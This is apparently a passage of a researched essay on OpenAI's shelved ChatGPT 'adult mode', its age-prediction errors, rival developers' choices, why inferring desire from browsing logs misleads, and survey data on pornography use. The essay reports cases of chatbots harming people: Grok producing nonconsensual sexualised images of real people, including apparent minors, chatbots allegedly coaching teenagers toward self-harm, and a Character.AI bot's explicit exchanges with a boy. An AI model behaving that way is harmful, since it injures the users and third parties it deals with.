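OpenAI began to reconsider whether to allow adult content in May 2024, when it published the first Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. GZERO Media reports that models were still supposed to refuse a request for a "steamy story" set on a train, but OpenAI said it was exploring how to offer such content in age-appropriate contexts. Some employees proposed pornography-related products that year. Others objected that OpenAI was already struggling to make its main services safe, and the proposals did not lead to any products.

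In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode", in a passage quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?* People who comment on the Model Spec are not typical users, so their support shows that some people wanted the mode but not how many. The February update to the spec allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts, according to Fortune (2025), and OpenAI presented it as a move away from "AI paternalism".

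### The promise of an adult mode

In August 2025 the podcaster Cleo Abram asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* quotes his answer. He said OpenAI could do many things that would increase growth or revenue but would be "very misaligned" with its long-term goal of serving its users. When Abram pressed him for an example, he said, "Well, we haven't put a sex bot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Abram said such an avatar seemed likely to increase the time people spent in the app, and Altman agreed.

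Altman distinguished between what holds people's attention and what they would want on reflection. He expected people to spend more time with the avatar, but he didn't take that as proof that it would be good for them. He also had a commercial reason to make his company sound restrained.

Two months later Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults". In *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"*, Tangermann quotes him explaining that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax its restrictions. When the announcement drew criticism, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films.

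The August and October statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because a story an adult asks for is different from a character designed to keep users talking. But Altman had given few details, and many of OpenAI's staff and executives had not known the promise was coming.

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already limited its absolute ban on sexual content to content involving minors. It put erotica in a less restricted category, "sensitive content", which the model could produce only in particular contexts, such as educational, medical or historical ones, so erotica for its own sake would need the new mode.

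ChatGPT's adult mode was due in December 2025. That month Altman declared a "code red" and told teams to focus on the core of ChatGPT, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave early 2026 as the new date.

In January OpenAI told its council of outside advisers on well-being that it was going ahead. All the members opposed the plan, according to the Journal's sources. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to get access. One member, thinking of users who had taken their own lives after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". In early March the company postponed the launch again, and later that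 month a spokesperson told the Financial Times that the project was "on hold", as Business Today (2026) reports.

### What the 12% measures

The plan depended on telling adults from children. British and American laws make pornography sites check a visitor's age, but OpenAI began by estimating it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and the age the owner gave. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI treats the user as a minor and limits sexual, romantic and violent roleplay. Adults wrongly classed as minors can prove their age to an outside company, Persona, with a selfie or, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an identity document.

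The Journal reported that the system was "at one point" misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have let about 12 million of them into erotic chats. Tangermann repeated the figure without "at one point", which made an error rate from some stage of development sound current.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives a different figure, an error rate of about 10%, and takes it to mean that the system could misclassify one user in ten. Both figures could be right. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system classifies 12 of those minors as adults and 88 adults as minors. It would then misclassify 12% of the minors and 10% of all accounts.

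The 10% error rate is weak evidence of whether children are safe, because a system that classed everybody as an adult would also be wrong about 10% of these accounts and would let in every child.

Neither of OpenAI's two pages about the system gives an error rate. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the system performed about as well as others in the industry and would never be completely foolproof. OpenAI could let fewer minors through by treating more users of uncertain age as minors, but then more adults would have to verify their age or go without adult content.

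Clubic's *ChatGPT pour les ados* reports that in later tests by the child-safety group Common Sense Media, accounts registered to adults stayed in the adult version for days, even after testers told ChatGPT that the user was a teenager. ChatGPT did refuse to take part in explicit sexual roleplay. OpenAI said the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice.

### Why OpenAI stopped, and what its rules permit now

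OpenAI publicly explained the hold by saying it wanted to focus on other products. It told the Financial Times that it would study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

The Next Web, drawing on the same newspaper's reporting, describes other obstacles. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When they trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, and the engineers struggled to filter this out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

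Some executives had objected too, including Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, who later lost her job. OpenAI says it fired her over a sex discrimination complaint, which she denies, and not for opposing the plan, according to Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

Much of this account comes from unnamed people, some of whom probably opposed the feature and had reason to stress its problems. But their explanation is compatible with the company's, because a company that decides to focus has an obvious reason to drop a product that is difficult to build, legally risky and not very profitable.

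The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The summary of that August's Model Spec changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) dealt mainly with teenagers and accuracy and did not mention erotica for adults.

Legal pressure has grown since the hold. The attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, according to *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* in The Indian Express.

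The OpenAI usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 forbid sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content, anything that sexualises children, and exposing minors to sexual content. They do not list consensual erotica for adults as a forbidden use. But they also forbid getting around OpenAI's safeguards, so an adult who tricks ChatGPT into writing an erotic scene may still break the rules.

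Users have noticed the difference between what the policies forbid and what the model refuses. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a forum post, a paying customer drafting a novel complains that ChatGPT stopped helping with tasteful adult scenes. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about sexual and romantic roleplay. Adults can leave it off, so the restriction may not be total. The usage policies, the Model Spec and the chatbot's behavior could lead to different conclusions about whether OpenAI allows erotica.

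### What other developers chose

Elon Musk's company xAI went much further, giving its chatbot, Grok, a scantily dressed avatar called Ani and a "Spicy" mode. Users then began asking Grok to "digitally undress" people in photographs, and large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, made without their consent, appeared on the social network X. Most of those pictured were women, and researchers reported that some appeared to be minors, according to Shrivastava.

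Musk first said he would limit the feature to paying users. Thubron reports that some regions banned Grok and that xAI had to make changes. In March 2026, three teenagers sued the company, accusing it of letting child sexual abuse material spread. The same month, Musk said that Grok's video tool would allow anything "allowed in an R-rated movie".

Grok is a poor guide to what would have happened with OpenAI's adult mode, because adult mode was to produce only text. A fake nude of a classmate has a real victim, unlike a written scene between invented adults. A log of requests for such pictures would record what the users wanted but not what the classmate wanted.

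Meta bans nudity and sexual activity on Facebook and Instagram but lets its chatbot take part in romantic roleplay. The company says the roleplay is not available to accounts registered to minors. But when Common Sense Media tested Meta AI and Grok in late 2025 and early 2026, both sometimes sent teenagers explicit or sexualised content, according to the Journal.

Character.AI built its business on conversations, many of them romantic, with chatbot characters. After a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself, his mother sued the company, alleging that he had been in love with one of its chatbots and had exchanged explicit messages with it. The company settled the case and blocked teenagers from open-ended chats, its main product, even though they plainly wanted to use it, but kept it available to adults.

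404 Media reported that people also use Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini for erotic roleplay, regardless of what the terms of service permit. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, responded to Altman's announcement by saying that people often confuse AI erotica with AI romance. She was more worried about romance because it could leave users vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot.

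Replika's users clearly went on wanting erotic roleplay after the company removed it in 2023, since their complaints won part of it back.

### The arguments on each side

The main argument for allowing erotica is adult autonomy. Adults may legally read erotic novels, and it isn't obvious why a company should refuse to help write one. Some OpenAI employees also argued that the case for blocking erotic chats resembled older arguments for banning other taboo subjects, such as LGBT content. Another reason is financial. The Journal reports that Altman has suggested explicit content would increase growth and revenue.

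The most concrete argument against allowing adult content is that minors could access it, because even a small error rate in age checks would affect a very large number of children. This is an argument for better age checks, though, and would be much weaker if they worked well.

Dependence is harder to judge. Internal documents listed the risks that staff foresaw: compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift towards more extreme material, and less time for offline relationships. OpenAI's promise of long-term research suggests that it did not yet know how common these problems would be. If Askell is right, banning erotica would also leave much of the problem unsolved, because users can become dependent on a chatbot that never writes anything explicit.

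Companies facing the same demand can make opposite decisions, partly because some have more to lose from bad publicity. As a hypothetical example, suppose an adult mode would earn either of two companies $200 million a year, and the bad publicity would cost each of them 1% of its other revenue. A start-up with $50 million in other revenue would lose only $0.5 million, so it would launch the mode. A company with $30 billion would lose $300 million, more than the mode would earn, so it would not. This fits The Next Web's observation that smaller, less closely watched companies serve the market for AI-generated adult content.

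The investors' phrase "relatively small upside" is weak evidence that few people wanted an adult mode, because a product can attract millions of users and still add little to the income of a company that size.

OpenAI's decisions also affect the usage figures in the last section. ChatGPT restricted erotica throughout the period that Chatterji and colleagues sampled, so their 0.4% for games and role play partly reflects OpenAI's rules. If the company launches an adult mode, that share could rise sharply even if people want erotica no more than before.

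## What a learner concludes when it treats attention as desire

If a company relaxes its rules and erotic roleplay doubles, a naive learner will infer that people want it twice as often as before, because the learner assumes a fixed link between how often people do something and how much they want it. This link has a standard mathematical form, which makes it easier to see what the learner assumes and where those assumptions fail.

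### Turning counts into wants

Utility is a number for how much a person wants an option. The most common formula in AI research, the softmax or Boltzmann rule, makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its utility:

chance of choosing A = exp(β × utility of A) / sum of exp(β × utility) over all options

The number β measures how reliably people pick what they like best. If β is zero they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost always choose their favourite. Dividing the chance of choosing A by the chance of choosing B cancels the sum, and taking the natural logarithm (ln) gives:

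utility of A − utility of B = (1/β) × ln(choices of A / choices of B)

A learner that trusts this formula needs only two counts to compare two wants.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the rule the default model of imperfectly predictable choice in reinforcement learning, where software learns from rewards. The rule also underlies the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings. Pitis derives it from a few assumptions, chiefly that how often someone chooses A relative to B does not depend on the other options. But the proof concerns how an artificial agent should choose, so it is not evidence that people browse the web this way.

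In the invented population of 100 web users, adult sites got 250 of the week's 5,000 visits. Suppose health sites got 25. With β set to 1, the difference in utility is ln(250/25) = ln(10), or about 2.3. From this, the learner infers a strong general preference for pornography over health.

### Where the inference fails

The data do not support the word "strong." Doubling β and halving every utility would leave the predicted visits unchanged, so, as Pitis points out, a learner can infer only their product from choices. With β at 10, the same log gives a utility difference of 0.23. Someone with a slight preference who acts on it reliably can leave the same record as someone with a strong preference who acts erratically.

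The ratio also mixes how many people act with how often each of them does. Five heavy users made 200 of the 250 adult visits. Without them, the ratio would be 50 to 25 and the difference would be ln(2), or about 0.7, so those five people account for about 1.6 of the 2.3. If 30 people visited adult sites and 25 different people made the health visits, counting people instead of visits gives ln(30/25), or about 0.2.

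A learner with only the totals must also assign everyone the same utilities, which gives each person a 5% chance of choosing an adult site on each visit. If everyone makes 50 visits a week, the chance that a given person makes no adult visits is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. The learner would expect about eight of the hundred people to stay away from adult sites, but seventy do. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) explains that when researchers fit this kind of model to a whole population, the utility represents what people have in common and the error term absorbs the differences between them. In this example, the error term would absorb the seventy people's lack of interest in adult sites.

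The formula treats every visit as a new choice among the same options, so it gives more weight to wants that recur. Someone who finds a lump may read one health page, book an appointment and never need the page again. That visit could matter more to her than anything else she did online that year. An interest in pornography returns after a person satisfies it, so it produces more visits even if much less depends on each one.

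The log doesn't record her appointment, a good night's sleep or an evening with friends. A learner that listed these as options would have to take the logarithm of zero visits and conclude that people disliked them infinitely. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, point out that some values, such as wanting public debate that supports democracy, hardly ever appear as a choice that software could record. Similarly, someone who wants websites to publish explicit pictures only with the consent of the people in them has no link to click that would express this.

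Options also differ in how easily people come across them. Pitis gives a version of the rule in which each option starts with its own probability, before utility has any effect. If that probability stands for exposure, the formula becomes:

ln(choices of A / choices of B) = β × difference in utility + ln(exposure to A / exposure to B)

Suppose advertisements, pop-ups and links put adult sites in front of people five times as often as health sites. Exposure then accounts for ln(5), or about 1.6, of the 2.3. If they did so ten times as often, exposure would account for the full 2.3, leaving nothing to attribute to preference.

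Cost and privacy also affect what people look at, separately from what they want. People can take a health question to a doctor or a friend, but many would look at pornography only on their own phone. When Britain's age checks cut visits to Pornhub by 47%, a learner without the exposure term would have inferred that Pornhub's utility fell by about 0.6 relative to any site whose traffic held steady.

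Even the number of options is unclear, because a learner could compare either sites or categories. If the 250 adult visits were spread evenly over ten sites and all 25 health visits went to one, every site got 25 visits. The learner would find a difference of ln(1) = 0 between sites and ln(10) ≈ 2.3 between categories.

Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company paints some of its buses blue. The softmax rule treats the blue bus as a new option and predicts that only a third of commuters will now drive, with the rest split evenly between red and blue buses. In reality, nearly all the drivers would keep driving. Pitis mentions a remedy, the nested logit model, which groups similar options and models the choice between groups separately from the choice within them. But someone has to decide which options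 belong together, because the counts alone don't determine the grouping.

### Why more data does not fix it

The softmax rule allows for mistakes but treats them as random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that people can depart from what they want in systematic ways. Random mistakes average out over a million visits, but if people are consistently more impulsive than they would like to be, more visits only give a more precise measure of that impulsiveness.

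Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, compare records of behaviour to sonar. A submarine's crew knows only when echoes return and needs physics to turn those times into distances. Inferring a state of mind from a click likewise requires a theory of how states of mind lead to clicks, even though behaviour seems easier to interpret. More clicks would improve predictions of the next click but would not provide that theory.

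In an audit of Facebook, the speed of people's decisions appeared to affect what its software learned. The algorithm that ranks posts placed those by friends of a different race lower for American users, even after the researchers accounted for how interested users were in the posts. An audit in India found the same for Hindu users and posts by their Muslim friends. Yet users said they valued posts by friends inside and outside their own group about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, which learns from more deliberate decisions, did not show the same bias. In a separate laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to make people's choices more biased.

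The audit did not cover explicit content, but the same problem could arise wherever people click quickly. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that records collected in large volumes over-represent fast, emotional reactions. A person can make dozens of quick clicks in the time it takes to make one considered decision. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Netflix users, who tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. A learner that counted only what people streamed would miss the tastes recorded in their watch lists.

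### False conclusions about desire

These errors, and those that publishers and developers introduce when they assemble web data, would give a naive learner false beliefs about what people desire, how strongly they desire it and how many people share the desire.

| About | False conclusion | What could leave the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Pornography matters far more to people than health | One want recurs, while a single page satisfies the other |
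| Strength | British desire for Pornhub almost halved in fifteen days | The site began checking ages |
| Strength | Someone who generates a story 21 times wants it 21 times as much | The first 20 attempts were disappointing |
| Breadth | Nearly everyone wants some pornography | A few people look often and most never do |
| Breadth | Wolof speakers are unusually interested in it | Software mislabelled spam as Wolof |
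| Content | The most common kinds are the ones people like best | Publishers find them cheap to make, or sites play them automatically |
| Content | Latina women are mainly of sexual interest | Pornography sites use the word in captions more than other publishers do |
| Content | People want to do what they watch | They enjoy it only as fantasy |
| Content | The people in a popular video agreed to its publication | The log records only viewers |

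The last two mistakes could persist even if a learner measured every viewer's interest perfectly. The options in a browsing log are pages and videos, so the formula can at most estimate the utility of viewing something. Inferring the utility of doing it requires a separate assumption, which is false for other kinds of entertainment, such as murder mysteries, which millions of people read without wanting to kill anyone or discover a body.

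Some people want to act out what they watch and others would be horrified to, but a learner can't tell them apart from a log. The difference between enjoying a fantasy and wanting it to happen is especially clear with coercion. A user who writes a coercion scene with a chatbot decides what happens and can stop whenever she likes. Real coercion would take that control away, so her enjoyment of the scene is not evidence that she would welcome being coerced.

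The mistake about consent concerns the person filmed. If a million people watch a video that someone published without the permission of the woman in it, the log records the viewers' decisions but not hers. The formula assigns utilities only to people who make choices in the data, so her objection can't lower the video's score. A learner that treated viewing as the measure of what "people" want would rank the video by its audience and leave out the person with the most at stake. Even if she had agreed to appear, the views wouldn't show it, because she made that decision separately, before anyone watched.

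### An impulsive and a reflective self

Even a log of one person's visits, with every cost and option recorded, would be hard to interpret if that person is in conflict with herself. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose party host appeared earlier, built a mathematical model of this. In it, a reflective self and an impulsive self share control over a stream of items such as posts or videos. The model has four terms:

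- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. The paper calls this the content's span.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, who then moves straight on to the next one. The paper calls this moreishness, after the quality that makes it hard to stop eating potato chips.

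A session has two phases. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v − W from each. Once she has had enough, she would like to leave, but the impulsive self may keep her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those are worth nothing to her, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

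The reflective self also decides whether to visit. She knows how she tends to behave, so she stays away if the visit's net value would be negative.

Raising p makes the first expression larger and the second smaller. Suppose a video site's clips are worth v = 1.5 each to a viewer, her time is worth W = 1 per clip, and q is 0.9, so she wants ten clips on average. If the site changes only how moreish its clips are, this happens:

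| Moreishness (p) | Clips per session | Net value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | She stops visiting | 0 |

Someone who saw only session lengths would think a site was pleasing a user more and more, until she suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user a net value of zero. Sessions lengthen as moreishness rises for as long as she keeps visiting, and she stops only when the visits are no longer worth anything to her.

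The site could also have reached 13 clips by making them interesting for longer. With p at zero and q at about 0.923, the viewer would want all 13 clips and her net value would be 6.5 instead of 2. The session length is the same in both cases, so a learner can't use it to tell which change the site made.

The model also implies that someone with no recorded visits may still want the content. At p = 0.85 the viewer values the clips more than her alternatives but makes no visits because she expects to watch too many. Some of the seventy people in the invented population who never open an adult site could be like her, while others have no interest at all. A naive learner would treat them all the same.

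Moreishness isn't always harmful. If more moreish clips are also more enjoyable, with v = 1.5 + 0.4 × p, the viewer's net value rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9. Longer sessions can also leave the user worse off without any impulsiveness, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. The paper proves that longer sessions can come with lower welfare only if the content is either more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value per item.

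The paper also gives conditions under which engagement is a good guide. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, choosing whatever people watch longest loses them little value. For example, suppose p never exceeds 0.1, every clip's value is within 0.05 of 1.5, and the best available session has ten clips and a net value of 5. The formula then limits the loss to about 1.2.

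This is a theoretical result, and nobody has used it to estimate p for pornography. Some evidence of a similar conflict comes from social media. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards they used Facebook 22% less and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use had been habit. Pornography may be more or less moreish than Facebook, and p probably varies widely between viewers.

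### Can choices reveal which self is in charge?

*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommendation systems can't infer second-order preferences, meaning what people want to want, from behaviour. Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, reach a more hopeful result about a related problem. In their model, a deliberate system makes a fixed share of choices and always picks the best option, while an automatic system makes the rest, picking each option with probability proportional to its attractiveness. They prove that an observer could work out the share, the deliberate ranking and the attractiveness of every option from choices alone.

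The observer would need to see how often the person chose each option from every possible set of two and three. A browsing log rarely records what else a person could have chosen, let alone all those combinations. Under the model, a ratio of visits proves little without that data. Someone who makes ten adult visits for every health visit could have a deliberate system that always prefers the health site, as long as that system controls fewer than one choice in eleven.

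Calling the deliberate system's ranking the person's true preference is a further assumption. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what an inner rational self would have wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues openly side with the reflective self. In a dialogue by Lyngs and colleagues, a libertarian executive asks who the company is to decide which of a person's conflicting desires should win, and adds that sometimes people just want to indulge. That is a fair objection to assuming that everyone who watches pornography would rather not. But it doesn't justify the naive learner's method, which also involves a judgement about conflicting desires because it gives impulsive clicks as much weight as considered decisions.

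### The case for revealed preference

Economists had good reasons for relying on choices. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the theory to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 wanted to rid economics of utility because nobody could observe it. He tried to derive what economists believed about consumer demand from rules about consistent choices. For example, a shopper who buys tea when she could have afforded coffee should not buy coffee when she could have afforded the same tea. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a limited set of choices.

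Revealed preference theory requires information about what a person could have chosen and at what price. Visit counts include neither, so the naive learner applies the theory poorly. Age checks supplied some of the missing information by making access harder. Americans who turned to VPNs evidently thought watching was worth the trouble and expense. That inference is sound, but it is much narrower than anything the learner drew from 250 visits.

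Some defenders go further and hold that preferences in economics are just patterns of choice. The best-known statement of this view is an essay by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, which the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) describes as pushing back against enthusiasm for psychology and brain research in economics. On this view, saying that people prefer pornography to health means only that they choose it more often in the circumstances observed. The claim then avoids most of the objections above, but it no longer implies anything about what would be good for people or what they would choose if circumstances changed.

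Beck argues that even this modest version fails, because identifying a preference requires knowing what the person believed. In his example, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado. Someone who follows a misleading link to an adult site, expecting a news story, has made the same kind of mistake. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that economists can take beliefs into account when they describe the options and still treat preference as a matter of behaviour. Under that description, Sam chose what he thought was avocado, and the visitor chose what he thought was a news story. This works if the economist knows the link was misleading, but a log usually records only the address of the page that opened.

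Relying on people's choices also has a practical defence, since the alternatives have problems of their own. Bernheim, who with Antonio Rangel proposed defining welfare directly in terms of choice, argues that attempts to measure well-being run into serious conceptual difficulties. Choices at least come from the people themselves, not from an expert's opinion of how they should live. They also help predict behaviour well. A company that wants to know how many servers a pornography site will need next month should look at last month's visits, and need not ask whether the viewers endorse them.

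In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that revealed preference is good enough in many cases, and that economists should worry only where they have a specific reason to doubt its assumptions. But they show that choices alone can never establish which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data on perfectly rational people.

In one of their examples, a person is happiest when only an apple is available. If there is candy too, she is happier eating the candy than resisting it, so she rationally chooses candy every time. An observer who let her remove the candy in advance might still not discover the problem. If restricting herself would make her feel weak, she would always keep the candy, although she would be happier if someone else had taken it away. A viewer who feels the same way about an adult site would make exactly the same choices as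 someone who is simply glad that it exists.

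## What people say they want, and how far to believe them

If choices can't show whether people are glad of what they watch, researchers could ask them, but the best-known analysts of sexual searches think that is a mistake. Ogas and Gaddam, who collected the Dogpile searches, argue that searches show what people hide from interviewers. The economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, a former data scientist at Google, makes the same case at greater length in *Everybody Lies* (2017).

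### The case for searches

People answering a survey gain nothing by admitting to something embarrassing, and may feel judged. When they type into a search box, they are usually alone and have a reason to be accurate, because a false query brings the wrong results.

Stephens-Davidowitz compares survey answers with condom sales. American women's answers about how often they have sex with men and how often they use a condom imply about 1.1 billion condoms a year. Men's answers imply 1.6 billion. The two figures can't both be right, and shops sell fewer than 600 million. People seem to exaggerate how often they have sex, how often they use condoms, or both.

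Searches can reveal interests that people wouldn't mention to a pollster, but a search is reliable evidence only that someone wanted to see something. Stephens-Davidowitz found that some women search for violent pornography, and he warns readers not to infer that these women want to experience violence.

### Do people lie about watching?

Older surveys probably missed most viewers. In five telephone surveys over five years, only 13% to 15% of American internet users said they ever visited adult sites, according to Pew Research Center's *Adult Content Online* (2005). Very few of the researchers and internet experts Pew talked to believed those figures.

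In 2013 Pew found that 12% of adults online said they watched pornographic videos, including 25% of men and 8% of women. The Week's *Why Americans still can't admit to watching porn* inferred that close to 88% had lied, but that would follow only if every adult online watched pornography.

People now report watching much more pornography than they used to. In a 2022 survey by the Survey Center on American Life, 57% of men aged 30 to 49 said they had watched pornography in the past month, and 42% in the past week, according to the Institute for Family Studies. Some of the increase is probably real, but the way researchers ask people also affects their answers. *Increase in the Prevalence of Online Pornography Use*, a study of Polish browsing records, explains that people under-report behaviour that breaks social norms and forget more over longer periods. It also makes a difference whether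 a person or a computer asks the questions.

Browsing records are an imperfect check on what people say. A market research company tracked the browsing of 3,018 consenting Germans for a year from June 2018. *A Re-evaluation of Online Pornography Use in Germany* (von Andrian-Werburg, Siegers and Breuer, 2023) found that 66% of the men and 26% of the women visited a pornography site at least once. In the Polish records, the share was similar among female internet users (27%) but lower among male users (47%).

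German surveys give higher figures for pornography use than the tracking does, which is hard to reconcile with Germans widely hiding their viewing from pollsters. In an earlier German survey, 90% of men and 42% of women aged 31 to 45 said they used pornography, which averages 66% if the sexes are equally represented. The tracking found 49% in that age group. The gap doesn't mean that Germans exaggerate their use, because the survey also covered pornography watched offline, and people in the panel could pause the tracking whenever they liked.

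American records point the same way. In *Holier Than Thou*, Shen and Sood (2023) used software that logged visits whatever the browser's privacy settings, including private mode. Of 1,200 people, 32% visited a pornography site in June 2022. They treat that as a minimum, since people probably avoid looking for pornography on a machine they know is monitored.

People may be less accurate about how much they watch. Von Andrian-Werburg and colleagues cite an average of 37 minutes a week from the Italian network study and 24 minutes from a comparable survey, about a third less. The two studies covered different people, so the gap could come from underreporting or from differences between the groups.

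Some researchers suspect that religious people in particular under-report how much pornography they watch. Religious people say they watch less than others do, yet people in more religious American states search more for sexual content. PsyPost describes a study in which 208 Americans read about this discrepancy, and the more religious participants tended to resist the finding. They had some reason to, because a state's search total doesn't show who did the searching. If 60% of a state's residents are religious, the other 40% could still make most of its sexual searches.

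### How many people disapprove

In March 2025 Pew asked 3,605 American adults about the morality of viewing pornography, and 52% called it morally wrong, 15% morally acceptable and 32% not a moral issue. Evans and Corichi (2026), in *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, break the answers down:

| Group | Morally wrong | Morally acceptable | Not a moral issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47% | 19% | 33% |
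| Women | 58% | 11% | 31% |
| Aged 18–29 | 45% | 21% | 33% |
| Aged 30–49 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| Aged 50–64 | 54% | 11% | 34% |
| Aged 65 and over | 67% | 9% | 24% |

Religion divides people on pornography more than age or sex does. Among White evangelical Protestants, 80% say viewing it is wrong, compared with 28% of people with no religion.

The answers a poll offers affect its result. Gallup's annual poll asks whether a behaviour is morally acceptable or morally wrong, and in May 2026 it found that 64% considered pornography wrong, according to the news site Zeale. If opinion hadn't changed since Pew's survey, most of the extra 12 points would have to come from the 32% who told Pew it wasn't a moral issue, and more than a third of that group would have called it wrong when they had to choose.

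Opinion may also have changed. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of pornography among political independents fell by 11 points in a year. Age differences have lasted longer. In 2013 Gallup found that 49% of adults under 35 considered pornography acceptable, compared with 19% of those 55 and over.

Commentators often compare such polls with usage figures and accuse the public of hypocrisy. In 2013, 29% of Americans told the pollster PRRI that watching pornography was acceptable. The Week's *Today in hypocrisy* contrasted this that year with the claim that 30% of internet traffic is pornographic. Even if that claim were true, the 29% who approved could have produced all of the traffic.

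Data on the two main American parties show how little can be learned from comparing approval of pornography with its use. In Pew's survey, 65% of Republicans and 39% of Democrats called viewing it wrong. In Shen and Sood's browsing data, 30% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats visited a pornography site during the month. Disapproval clearly doesn't translate directly into abstaining. But 34% of Republicans told Pew that viewing was not wrong, so in principle every Republican visitor could have come from that group. To find people who watch pornography and disapprove of it, researchers have to measure both in the same person.

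### People who watch and disapprove

Combining two surveys gives a minimum for the share of pornography viewers who think watching it is wrong. In a sample matched to the American population, Grubbs, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Addiction or Transgression?*, found that 1,424 of 2,519 people (57%) had used pornography in the past year. If 57 of every 100 adults watch and 52 think watching is wrong, at least 9 must do both, because 57 + 52 = 109. Those 9 are about 16% of viewers. The share could be as high as 91%, if all 52 who think watching is wrong also watch.

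Psychologists call a conflict between people's values and their behavior moral incongruence. In *Pornography Problems Due to Moral Incongruence*, Grubbs, Perry and colleagues developed a model in which people come to see their viewing as a problem either because they have lost control of it or because it violates their values even though they watch little. Two men who both watch once a week could therefore answer very differently when asked if they are addicted.

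The 2020 study supports this. More religious people used pornography less, but their use was more strongly linked to calling themselves addicted. *A global investigation of the Moral Incongruence Model of Pornography Use* (Bőthe, Michaud and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 66,994 people across 34 countries. Reported problems were moderately to strongly linked to how often people watched, but only weakly to religiosity. The link between watching and problems was stronger among people who disapproved more.

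The best estimate of how many users are conflicted about their use comes from Ince, Tiego and colleagues (2025), *Profiles of problematic pornography use and religiosity-based moral incongruence*. They surveyed 1,356 American and 944 British men who used pornography. Their advertisement described a study of male sexual behaviour and did not mention problems, so it shouldn't have attracted unusually many troubled users. They then used a statistical method to group men who gave similar answers about religion, disapproval, frequency of use and symptoms such as failed attempts to cut down.

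| Group | Share of male users |
|---|---|
| Little or no sign of either problem | About 67–75% |
| Moderate loss of control (British sample only) | 14% |
| Religious moral conflict only | 4–8% |
| Loss of control only | 6–10% |
| Both | 6–8% |

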